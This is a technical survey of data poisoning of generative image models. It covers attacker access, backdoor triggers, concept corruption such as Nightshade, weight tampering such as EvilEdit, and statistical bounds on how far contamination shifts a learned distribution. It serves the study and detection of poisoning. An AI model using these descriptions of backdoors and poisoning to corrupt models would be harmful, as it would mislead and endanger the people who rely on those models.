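# Data poisoning of generative models and how to detect a corrupted learned distribution

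## What generative models learn and what it means to poison them

A generative model is a machine-learning system that trains on a collection of samples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces new samples like them. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of that collection to change what the model produces. The earliest poisoning attacks, in 2006 and 2008, targeted worm detectors and email spam filters, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Unlike a spam filter, a face generator doesn't give answers that a person can mark right or wrong. It produces faces from a distribution, which determines what share of them smile or wear glasses and which kinds of face never appear. Poisoning a generative model means changing that distribution.

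Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) describe this formally in *The Devil is in the GAN*. They start with the space of all possible outputs, such as every colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and a probability distribution on it, such as the distribution of pictures of human faces. The model is a function G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. Training adjusts G until G(z), for random z, follows the distribution of faces.

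The clean distribution is the one the builder wants the model to learn. The learned distribution is the distribution of the samples the trained model produces. The builder has only a finite set of training samples and has to trust that they came from the clean distribution.

### Three training objectives

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, two neural networks train against each other:

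$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The symbol E means an average. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator G. Training adjusts D to raise the whole sum and adjusts G to lower it, which G does by producing images that D rates as likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that for a fixed generator the best D outputs p_data/(p_data + p_G), the data's share of the combined density at that image. With that D, the sum reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when the generator's distribution equals the training distribution. The proof assumes that training can adjust the distributions directly. Real GANs adjust the weights of neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the convergence result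 doesn't apply to them.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, starts from maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which the training samples are as probable as possible. For most networks nobody can compute that probability, so training raises a lower bound on it:

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

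An encoder q compresses the image x into a short code z, and a decoder rebuilds the image from z. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The KL term (a measure of distance defined below) penalizes codes that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Because of that penalty, a code drawn at random from the bell curve should decode into a plausible new image.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The simplified objective of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, is

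$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,n}\left\| \, n - n_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n,\; t\right) \right\|^2$$

Here n is random noise, usually written ε, but ε has a different meaning below. Each training step takes an image x, picks one of 1,000 noise levels t, mixes image and noise in the proportions for that level, and penalises the squared error of the network's estimate of the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and subtracts the estimate a little at a time. Estimating noise teaches the network a distribution because the best estimate at each level is proportional to the score, the gradient of the log-density. In the notation of *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), the estimate is approximately −σ∇log p, where σ is the size of the noise. Subtracting the estimated noise therefore moves the image towards regions where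 training data are denser.

The training set enters all three objectives as an average over its samples, and no term distinguishes a photograph the builder chose from one an attacker inserted.

### Prompts, and joint, marginal and conditional distributions

Suppose half the faces in a dataset smile and half wear glasses. These figures give the marginal distributions, which describe how often each feature occurs on its own. The joint distribution describes how often each combination of features occurs, and the marginals don't determine it. With these marginals, the share of faces that both smile and wear glasses could be 25% or 50%. A conditional distribution describes how often other features occur among faces that share a given one. Among faces with glasses, half smile in the 25% case and all smile in the 50% case.

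Conditioning a model on a class or a text prompt uses the same idea. The training data are now pairs of an image x and a caption c, drawn jointly. Ho and Salimans note that the only change to the diffusion network is that it receives c as an extra input. The model then learns a conditional distribution p(x | c) for every prompt, all stored in the same weights. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) had done the equivalent for GANs. An attacker can now also corrupt the pairing of images and captions. Swapping the captions of cats and dogs, in equal numbers, changes neither the images nor how often each caption appears, but the trained model produces a dog for every cat prompt.

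Conditioning also complicates later testing of the model. Most samplers use guidance, which at each step combines the estimate made with the prompt and the estimate made without it, as (1 + w) times the first minus w times the second. A larger w gives images that fit the prompt more clearly and vary less. An unpoisoned model can therefore still produce a distribution narrower than its training set, so any comparison has to hold w fixed.

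### Adding samples and altering them

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A poisoned sample is then any training sample that someone added or altered to change the model. The contamination share, ε, is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned samples.

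Inserting false examples can dilute part of the clean distribution, while modifying existing examples can erase it, even when the contamination share ε is nearly the same. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 captioned images, 100 of them fire engines. An attacker who adds 100 false fire engines reaches ε = 100/10,100, just under 1%, and all the genuine fire engines remain, making up half of the images with that caption. An attacker who modifies the existing 100 reaches exactly 1% and leaves no genuine fire engines.

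Adding samples also changes the size of the dataset, which can reveal the attack. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, rank attacks by how much information a very simple detector would need to notice them. Attacks that change the number of samples rank lowest because the detector needs only the correct count. That check is realistic for a curated medical dataset, but not for images scraped from the web, which have no correct count to compare with.

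*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change the label, the content or both. Whether a person would notice the alteration matters more to someone screening a dataset. Dirty-label poison has a caption or label that visibly doesn't fit the image. Clean-label poison looks right to a person, and does its damage through pixel changes too faint to see or through the attacker's choice of images.

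### What the attacker can reach

Attacks assume very different levels of access, and results under one assumption are weak evidence about another. The weakest attacker has access only to data. The adversary in *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) controls a small part of the training set, takes no part in training, and sees neither the model's architecture nor the system that runs it. Mohus and colleagues assume much the same, except that their attacker knows the whole dataset.

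An attacker who controls the training procedure as well can rewrite the training objective. Much of the early work on diffusion models assumed this control but still used the word "poisoning". In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) reviewed five earlier attacks and found that all five altered the training objective as well as the dataset, and that three also altered the sampling process. Their own attack changed only the data and still worked. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) singles it out for changing only the data. Most backdoor attacks on generative models in the literature do require control over training, but Mohus and colleagues are too broad in writing that all existing ones do, since the adversary in *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* controls only the data.

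The remaining route is to release a finished model. Rawat and colleagues note that training StyleGAN, a GAN for high-resolution faces, took up to 40 days of GPU time, so companies download such models from public collections instead. An attacker can train a corrupt model from scratch or tamper with a good one, then upload it. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes one tampering method, EvilEdit, which plants hidden behaviour by changing a small number of weights, with no training or data. Strictly speaking, this is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, since the training samples can all be clean, but the victim still ends up with a learned distribution that differs from the clean one. Since an outsider can rarely rewrite someone else's training code, attacks that need control of training are mostly realistic for the model's publisher, an insider or a hired contractor.

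Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a released model can harm its victim. Many of these attacks stay dormant unless the attacker controls the random noise from which generation starts. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) argues that such attacks have little practical value, because the victim's machine draws the noise. It proposes a different threat, in which a victim downloads the model to make extra training images for a classifier, and the model inserts subtly wrong images of certain classes at a rate the attacker has set. Rawat and colleagues had already answered part of the objection about noise. An attacker can publish the model with example code that fixes the random seed, and a company that learns its model could produce illegal images will probably have to withdraw it even if it never has. The withdrawal argument concerns reputation and contracts, though,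 and Aiken and colleagues seem to have the better case on damage to the output itself.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers aim only for general degradation, which lowers the quality of everything the model produces. Mohus and colleagues say that most data poisoning against generated data has been of this kind. It is also the hardest kind to hide, because anyone who looks at the output can see it.

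A narrower attack corrupts one concept by damaging the conditional distribution for one or a few prompts and leaving the others alone. Nightshade, an attack from 2024, makes imperceptible changes to correctly captioned images, and a small number of these images is enough to make a prompt produce something else.

An attacker may also want to change a statistic of the output while each image still looks fine. Mohus and colleagues alter how often two features occur together without altering how common either one is, which changes the joint distribution but not the marginals. The Silent Branding attack of 2025 changes a simpler statistic, the frequency of a logo, which then appears in images whose prompts did not include it.

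Finally, a backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input, the prompt or the starting noise contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Rawat and colleagues require the backdoored model to produce samples from a target distribution of the attacker's choosing on trigger inputs, and from the clean distribution on ordinary inputs. They show that if the target images lie wholly outside the clean distribution, the model can meet both conditions exactly only when ordinary sampling has zero probability of drawing a trigger. A perfect backdoor of this kind therefore leaves the learned distribution unchanged as a normal user would sample it.

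A backdoor is easy to confuse with an attack on a finished model's inputs because it needs a trigger at the time of use. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that an existing classifier gets it wrong. The equivalent for an image generator is a strangely worded prompt that gets a forbidden picture past the safety rules. Neither attack changes the weights, so the next user gets the same model. Poisoning happens before or during training, and its effects stay in the model for every user until someone removes them. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues observe that the backdoor is the only attack in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the inputs.

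### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Measuring how far poison moved a distribution requires a distance, and the common distances can rank the same changes differently. For example, a face model might produce people of only three ages: 20, 30 and 80. One poisoned version moves 20% of the output from age 20 to age 30, and another moves 8% from age 20 to age 80.

| | Age 20 | Age 30 | Age 80 |
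|---|---|---|---|
| Clean distribution | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Ten-year shift | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Sixty-year shift | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the ten-year shift, that event is "the person is 30", which has probability 0.69 instead of 0.49, so the distance is 0.20. For the sixty-year shift, the distance is 0.08.

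Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving 20% of the mass by ten years gives an average of 0.20 × 10 = 2 years, and moving 8% by sixty years gives 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 years.

KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is the average log-ratio of two densities. Their order matters because the first one weights the average.

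| Measure | Ten-year shift | Sixty-year shift | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.08 | Ten-year |
| KL, clean distribution first | 0.088 | 0.065 | Ten-year |
| KL, learned distribution first | 0.083 | 0.125 | Sixty-year |
| Wasserstein | 2.0 years | 4.8 years | Sixty-year |

Total variation measures how much probability moved but not how far. Wasserstein distance measures both, but it needs a sensible measure of distance between samples, which is easy to define for ages and hard for photographs. KL divergence with the learned distribution first rises sharply when something rare becomes common, like the 80-year-olds here, who are nine times as frequent as they should be. With the clean distribution first, that ninefold rise gets a weight of only 0.01 and has almost no effect. Maximum-likelihood training minimises KL divergence with the *training* distribution first,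 which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the training data.

None of the four rows is uniquely correct. A guarantee that poison can move a model only slightly in total variation still allows a small number of outputs to be wildly wrong.

### Failing to learn, and learning the wrong thing

Suppose the builder of the face model notices that 9% of the faces it generates are of 80-year-olds. If the figure in the training set is 1%, the model failed to learn its data, which can happen without any attacker. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues describe a GAN whose generator collapses, mapping many different random inputs to the same image, so that its output lacks the variety of the data. Comparing the output with the training set exposes this kind of failure. If the figure in the training set is also 9%, the model has learned its data correctly, and the same comparison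 gives a distance of zero.

Total variation and Wasserstein distance both satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from the clean distribution to the learned one is at most the distance from the clean distribution to the training distribution plus the distance from the training distribution to the learned one. A check against the training set measures only the last of these distances, which good training makes small whether or not the data were poisoned. Testing on held-out data doesn't help if it came from the same contaminated pool, because it then contains the same poison in the same proportion.

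Standard practice has this gap. Ho and colleagues reported a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a common score for how far generated images are from a reference set, where lower is better) of 3.17 for their diffusion model against the training set, "as is standard practice", and 5.24 against a separate test set. Such scores can change little when a model is poisoned. Pan and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, with 10% of the training set poisoned, and measured FID on prompts other than the one under attack. The two poisoned models scored 5.46, slightly better than the clean model's 5.87, and 6.01, slightly worse.

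## What an ideal learner does with poisoned data

A model that matches its training data perfectly also reproduces any poison in them, in the same proportion. Let p be the clean distribution and q the distribution of the poisoned samples. If an attacker inserts samples until they make up a share ε of the training set, the training distribution m is a mixture:

$$m = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\, q$$

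An ideal learner has unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation. It learns the poisoned training distribution m exactly, so a fraction ε of its output is poison. This fraction is the baseline for comparing real attacks.

Statisticians call this formula Huber's contamination model, after a 1964 paper by Peter Huber. Wang and Tan (2021), in *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models*, use it in the usual way, to recover p, which is a Gaussian, when q can be anything. Ordinary training of a generative model tries to learn m instead.

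The formula applies when the attacker inserts samples. If the attacker instead alters existing samples, the training distribution becomes p − εr + εq, where r is the distribution of those samples before they were altered.

Dao, Ta and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset*, measured something close to the baseline. They mixed MNIST handwritten digits into CIFAR10 photographs, trained a hybrid of a GAN and a diffusion model, and measured the share of outliers in its output.

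| Digits in the training data | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in the output | 3.2% | 4.1% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

All four results are within one percentage point of the baseline. But this is an easy case, because digits look nothing like photographs and nobody chose them to do damage. The same paper proposes an objective designed to discard outliers, and using it cut the last figure to 3.8%.

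### Three objectives with the same optimum

Write g for the learned distribution. The average log-likelihood that g gives to the training data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}[\log g(x)] = -H(m) - \mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,g)$$

H(m) is the entropy of the training distribution, which training can't change. The likelihood is therefore highest when the KL divergence is zero, which requires g = m.

A VAE maximises a lower bound on this quantity. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is another KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution over codes for an image and the model's posterior distribution over codes given that image. With a flexible enough encoder, the gap is zero and the optimum is again g = m, but a different distribution can maximise the bound if the encoder is restricted.

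For a GAN with the best possible discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 + 2·JS(m, g). JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from m and from g to their midpoint, and it is zero only when g = m. Wang and Tan point out that a real discriminator gives only a lower bound on this divergence, which is exact only if the discriminator is flexible enough to match the best one.

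A diffusion model minimises squared error, so its best noise estimate for a noisy image is an average over all the training images, clean or poisoned, that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent statement for scores in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. The denoising loss equals the squared error in the score plus a constant that depends only on the data, so the exact score of the noised mixture minimises the loss. A sampler that follows the exact scores from pure noise down to zero noise produces samples from the mixture m.

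### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the clean data follow N(0,1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and 5% of the training samples come from N(10,1) instead.

A builder who fits a single Gaussian by maximum likelihood gets the mean and variance of the whole training set. The mean is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75, where the second term comes from the distance between the two groups. A builder who fits two Gaussians gets the correct mixture, N(0,1) with weight 0.95 and N(10,1) with weight 0.05.

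| Learned distribution | Average log-likelihood | Total variation from clean | Wasserstein from clean | Output between 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), ignoring the poison | −3.92 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One Gaussian, N(0.5, 5.75) | −2.29 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 0.09% |
| Two Gaussians | −1.62 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 4.8% |

The single Gaussian produces almost no poison, yet it is much further from the clean distribution than the two-component mixture is. About 15% of its output lies between 3 and 7, where there is almost no training data, clean or poisoned. Another 7% lies below −3, on the opposite side from the poison, because a Gaussian can only widen symmetrically. The mixture leaves the main mode intact, so anyone who identified the second component could delete it and recover the clean distribution.

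The mixture's distances from the clean distribution follow from m − p = ε(q − p). The total variation distance is ε times the total variation distance between p and q, which can't exceed 1, so it is at most 0.05 wherever the attacker puts the poison. The Wasserstein distance is ε times the Wasserstein distance between p and q, here 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and has no upper limit. Poison centred on 1,000 would leave the total variation distance at 0.05 but raise the Wasserstein distance to 50.

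The example also shows that the objectives penalize a model that leaves the poison out very differently. Under maximum likelihood, N(0,1) scores 2.30 worse per sample than the mixture, and moving the poison from 10 to 20 increases this gap to 9.80. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between N(0,1) and the mixture is only about 0.018, out of a possible 0.69, and moving the poison further away barely changes it. Both objectives have their optimum at m, but a GAN that misses a 5% mode is already very near that optimum.

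### How noise blends poison with clean data

Noise acts on each training sample separately, so adding it to a mixture gives a mixture of the noised parts with the same weights. At noise level t,

$$m_t = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_t + \varepsilon\, q_t$$

The score ∇log m_t equals ∇m_t divided by m_t. Since ∇p_t = p_t ∇log p_t, and likewise for q_t,

$$\nabla \log m_t = (1-w)\,\nabla \log p_t + w\,\nabla \log q_t, \qquad w = \frac{\varepsilon\, q_t}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_t + \varepsilon\, q_t}$$

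The score of the poisoned data is a weighted average of the clean score and the poison score. The weight on the poison score, w, differs from one noisy image to the next. (This w is unrelated to the guidance weight in the previous section.) By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the noisy image started out as a poisoned sample. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023) uses this interpretation of the weights to combine models trained on separate data sources.

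In the one-dimensional example, a noisy value is √ᾱ times the original value plus √(1−ᾱ) times random noise. The clean data stay N(0,1) at every noise level, while the poisoned data become N(10√ᾱ, 1), so their centre moves towards zero as noise increases.

| Signal kept, √ᾱ | Distance between centres | w at the clean centre | w at the poison centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 10 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
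| 0.3 | 3 | 0.06% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.98% | 5.02% |

At low noise, the poison forms a separate mode, so the score matches the clean score near the clean data and the poison score near the poison. At high noise, the poison's weight in the score, w, is close to 5% everywhere, and the network learns a single blend of the two scores. Dao and colleagues prove more generally that the Wasserstein distance between noised clean data and noised outliers shrinks as noise increases.

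Generation runs through the table from bottom to top. With a deterministic sampler in one dimension, paths can't cross, so the starting values stay in the same order. The highest 5% of them, those above about 1.64, end up in the poison mode and the rest end up in the clean one. Each output is therefore either entirely poison or entirely clean, not a mixture of the two.

Subtler poison is harder to separate from clean data. If the attacker's samples came from N(1,1), the row with distance 1 would describe the data with no noise. Even a perfect model would assign only an 8% probability of being poison to a value at the poison's centre. But this poison also changes the distribution less, with total variation from the clean distribution dropping to 0.02 and Wasserstein distance to 0.05.

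The poison share ε barely affects the low-noise score. With no noise, raising ε from 5% to 50% changes the score only in the empty region around 5. At distance 1, the same change raises w at the clean centre from 3% to 38%. A diffusion model therefore has to learn ε from intermediate noise levels, and Dennehy and colleagues show that this can work. They prove that for two Gaussians, under mild conditions, a small score error across the noise levels implies a small error in the proportions.

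### Why real models depart from the baseline

A network with limited capacity can behave a little like the single Gaussian, mixing features of the poison into outputs that should be clean and features of the clean data into poisoned outputs. *Generative Modeling through the Semi-dual Formulation of Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) describes a model trained on images of which 1–2% were outliers. Some of the ordinary images it generated had artefacts, and its handwritten digits had red or blue tints in the background. An ideal learner would have kept the ordinary images and the outliers separate.

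GANs can also drop a mode. The generator's updates depend only on how the discriminator rates images the generator already produces, so if none of them resembles the poison, little moves the generator towards it. This can protect a model by accident, but rare clean modes can disappear in the same way. The protection is also unreliable. In *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020), an ordinary GAN trained on CIFAR10 with MNIST outliers reproduced both.

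Diffusion models can produce the right kinds of image in the wrong proportions. Dennehy and colleagues trained one on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones, and used a classifier to count the digits in the output. With a standard noise schedule, the estimated share of ones had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule designed to make the scores less informative about the proportions, the error was 31%, although the digits looked about as good. They warn that samplers that save time by taking fewer steps may have the same problem. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) likewise finds that the choice of sampler and its settings can change how biased the output is, without retraining. A measured poison rate therefore depends on the sampler as well as the model.

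The idealisation leaves out the effect of duplicates. On a finite training set, the distribution that minimises the loss exactly only reproduces the training samples. Networks usually smooth over individual images, but they can memorise an image that appears many times. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training images are poisoned. ε is 5% whether they are 500 different pictures or one picture copied 500 times, but the copies are much easier to memorise. Pan and colleagues compared stamping a trigger on randomly chosen images with stamping it on images that already had duplicates in the training set. Stamping the duplicates produced outputs that resembled training images much more closely, and more outputs that didn't fit the prompt. This was one experiment on a small ten-class dataset, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

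Conditioning matters more than any of these for text-to-image models, because it changes which share counts. If n_c clean images and k_c poisoned ones carry caption c, an ideal learner's output for that prompt is poison at the rate

$$\varepsilon_c = \frac{k_c}{n_c + k_c}$$

An ideal learner's output for a prompt depends only on the training images with that caption. In Pan and colleagues' main experiments, 10% of the training set was poisoned, and every poisoned image came from another class and carried the caption of the target class. If the ten classes are equally large, a set of 10,000 images has 1,000 genuine garbage trucks and 1,000 stamped images from other classes with the same caption. The ideal learner then outputs poison for half of all garbage-truck prompts and for no others, so scores on the other prompts can stay normal. Poison makes up 5% of the outputs if every class is requested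 equally often and 50% if only garbage trucks are requested, and neither figure matches the 10% in the training set. Any claim that a model amplifies its poison therefore has to use ε_c, the poisoned share of images with caption c, as the baseline, which is 50% for garbage trucks here.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the conditional baseline on harmless data. The researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the ten digits, and trained a diffusion model to generate each digit on request. With guidance off, the colour shares in the output differed from the training shares by 2 percentage points. The gap widened as guidance increased, and about two thirds of that widening came between the two lowest settings.

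Guidance changes the target distribution even for a perfect network. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each image by a power of P(c | x), the probability that an image like x has caption c. Suppose a dataset has 100 fire engines captioned "fire engine", 900 dogs captioned "dog" and 100 dogs captioned "fire engine". Without guidance, half the output for "fire engine" is dogs. But only a tenth of the dog pictures have that caption, so guidance at strength 1 divides the odds of a dog by ten, and the dogs' share falls from 50% to about 9%. If a stamp appears only under the target caption, P(c | x) is as high for stamped images as for genuine ones, so guidance should leave the stamped images' share unchanged. Pan and colleagues, however, found that stronger guidance increased it.

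## How far contamination can move the fit, and objectives that limit it

An ideal learner reproduces poison because it treats every training sample as genuine. A builder who suspects that a share ε of the data is poisoned could instead try to recover the clean distribution p from the mixture (1−ε)p + εq, without knowing q or which samples came from it. Statisticians call this setting Huber's contamination model, and they usually study its minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method against the worst possible poison.

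### The error that no method can avoid

Some error remains even with unlimited data, because two different clean distributions can lead to the same training distribution. Suppose the clean data follow either N(0,1) or N(0.132,1), and the attacker controls 5% of the training set. The attacker puts the poison where the other Gaussian has the higher density, in proportion to the difference. The total variation distance between the two Gaussians is about 0.053, or 0.05/0.95, which is the largest distance at which 5% poison can make the two mixtures identical. Any method therefore gives the same estimate of the mean in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong by at least 0.066.

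The median reaches this limit. If all the poison lies far to the right, the mixture's median is the point with 0.5/0.95 = 52.6% of the clean data below it, which is 0.066. The average has no such limit. In the earlier Gaussian example, it moved to 0.5, and poison at 1,000 would have moved it to 50.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, study the same problem in d dimensions, for a Gaussian with an unknown mean and a known covariance. The smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant, the larger of d/n and ε², where n is the number of training samples. Only d/n shrinks as the dataset grows, so once it falls below ε², more data from the same contaminated source hardly helps. Ignoring constants, this happens at 400 samples per dimension when ε is 5%.

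### GANs as robust estimators

In many dimensions, Tukey's median is optimal, but taking the median of each coordinate separately no longer is. A point's depth is the smallest number of samples that a plane through it can leave on one side, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Even approximating it takes time that grows exponentially with d. Gao and colleagues noticed that Tukey's median minimises a lower bound on the total variation distance between the model and the data. A GAN's discriminator computes bounds of this kind, so GAN training might find a similarly robust estimate in reasonable time.

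The generator adds a learned shift to standard Gaussian noise, and the shift is the estimate of the mean. A total-variation GAN with logistic regression as its discriminator provably achieves the minimax rate if d/n + ε² is small and training finds the exact optimum. Gradient training may not find it. With 80% of the data from N(1,1) and 20% from N(10,1), the discriminator got stuck at a local optimum and drove the estimate steadily upwards, even from a good starting point.

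The original GAN objective was easier to optimise, but its robustness depended on the discriminator. A logistic regression discriminator compares only averages, so the best generator matched the average of all the data, including the poison. With one hidden layer in the discriminator, the estimate stayed near the true mean wherever the poison lay. The error was largest when the poison was fairly close to the clean data and shrank as it moved away. The researchers proved that the estimate also reaches the minimax rate with this network if its output weights are capped at order √(d/n) + ε, though their experiments worked without the cap.

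Wang and Tan studied the effect of the choice of divergence alone, assuming a perfect discriminator and unlimited data. They again fitted a single Gaussian.

| Divergence minimised | Guaranteed order of error | At ε = 1%, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ε | 0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger, or KL with the learned distribution first | √ε | 0.1 |
| KL with the training distribution first (maximum likelihood) | no bound | no bound |

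The guarantee for total variation holds for any poison when ε is below 25%. For KL with the learned distribution as the first argument, the proof only covers ε up to about 5%.

The √ε rate for Jensen–Shannon looks inconsistent with the better rate that Gao and colleagues proved for the same objective. Wang and Tan discuss a follow-up by some of the same researchers, which also capped the discriminator, and conclude that the cap considerably simplifies the proof of robustness. With the cap, the follow-up obtained the optimal rate even for a divergence that isn't robust on its own, so a GAN's objective alone doesn't determine its robustness.

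### Models that can represent the poison

These guarantees depend heavily on the model being a single Gaussian. It cannot represent a second cluster, so a robust fit can match the main cluster and ignore the rest. An image generator can represent both clusters, and if it is flexible enough, every divergence in the table is minimized at the poisoned mixture. A model that reproduces all of the poison can therefore still have error of order ε in total variation.

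Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020), in *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*, analyse a model closer to a real generator, a smooth map from a low-dimensional cube into the space of images. Their attacker may look at the whole dataset before choosing which samples to replace. They measure error as the largest difference in any smooth, bounded test function's average under the clean and learned distributions. If the generator fits the contaminated data as closely as possible, the outliers add at most 2Lε to its error, where L ≥ 1 limits how steep the map is. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below 0.1ε once n is large enough.

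The worst case for plain imitation is thus within a constant factor of the best that any method can achieve. This limits how much robust training can help, although the constants differ by a factor of at least 20, which leaves room for improvement in practice. The result assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the builder knows the dimension of the cube.

*Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs* (Uppal, Singh and Póczos, 2020) assumes instead that the clean density is smooth. Poison that makes up a share ε of the data adds an error of order ε under all the losses in the paper if its density is bounded, and making it smoother doesn't change this. Poison concentrated in a narrow spike can do more damage under some losses. For example, suppose the clean density is one-dimensional with a bounded slope, and the loss is the largest error at any single point. A spike of width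 h that contains all the poison has a height of about ε/h. A genuine bump of that width can't rise by more than about h, so a good estimator can reject anything taller. The tallest spike it can't reject has ε/h = h, which gives a height of √ε, or 0.1 when ε is 1%. Under total variation and Wasserstein losses, the damage stays at order ε.

They also show that a perfectly optimised GAN with large enough networks can reach order ε if the loss is smooth enough and the GAN trains on a smoothed estimate of the data instead of the raw samples. For such losses, sampling error alone is of order 1/√n, so about √n arbitrary outliers, or 1,000 in a dataset of a million, make little difference to the overall error. But an attacker interested in one rare kind of image would not care much about the overall error.

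### Moving every sample a little

Huber's model limits how many samples the attacker controls but not how far the attacker can move them. Faint pixel changes spread over a large part of a dataset are better modeled by limiting the distance instead. In *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, Liu and Loh (2021) let the attacker change every sample, as long as the Wasserstein distance between the clean and training distributions is at most r.

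The median does not protect against contamination bounded in Wasserstein distance. An attacker who moves 5% of the samples by a distance of 10 uses a Wasserstein budget of 0.5 and shifts the median of N(0,1) by at most 0.13, even if all those samples come from below the median. Moving every sample by 0.5 in the same direction uses the same budget and shifts the median by 0.5. Nobody can detect this second attack from the data alone, because the clean distribution could have been N(0.5,1).

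Liu and Loh fit Gaussian models with a Wasserstein GAN, which trains the generator to reduce the Wasserstein distance to the data. They restrict its discriminator to functions whose slope is at most B. The largest remaining difference in the average of any such function is then at most a sampling term of order √(d/n) plus Br/2. Together with a general lower bound, this shows that the method is optimal up to constants in many of the problems they study, again if training finds the global optimum. They note that earlier work found a Wasserstein GAN is not optimal for estimating a mean under Huber contamination. So a builder who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect can't count on one objective being best for both.

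### Diffusion models under a Wasserstein shift

Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding analysis for diffusion models in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*. They study a model that learns from a reference distribution and is then deployed to users who need samples from a slightly different one. Their theorem allows the target to be any distribution within a given distance of the reference, so it can be applied to poisoning by treating the poisoned training distribution as the reference and the clean distribution as the target.

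At time t, a noisy sample is e^(−t/2) times the original plus Gaussian noise of variance 1−e^(−t). The analysis runs from a small positive time t₀ to a late time T. For the estimator that the paper constructs, the squared error in the score, averaged over this period, is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{n\,(T-t_0)\,t_0^{d/2}} \;+\; \frac{W_2^2}{t_0\,(T-t_0)}$$

W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, is the square root of the least average *squared* distance that probability must move. The left-hand term is statistical and shrinks as n grows. The right-hand term comes from the shift, and no amount of data from the poisoned source removes it.

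The sampling error splits the same way. The KL divergence from the clean distribution to the model's output, both at noise level t₀, is at most a statistical term plus a contamination term, W₂²/(e^(t₀) − 1). With t₀ = 0.1 and W₂ = 0.1, the contamination term is 0.01/0.105 ≈ 0.095. An attacker could produce a W₂ of 0.1 by moving every sample by 0.1 or by moving 1% of the samples by 1.

This term has the form of a KL divergence between two Gaussians. If an attacker moves one sample by a distance s, its noisy versions before and after the move are Gaussians with the same variance and slightly different centres. The KL divergence between them is s²/(2(e^(t₀) − 1)). Averaging over all the samples gives half the term in the theorem, about 0.048 here. Less noise makes the same move easier to detect, so at t₀ = 0.01 the theorem's shift term is about 1.0 instead of 0.095.

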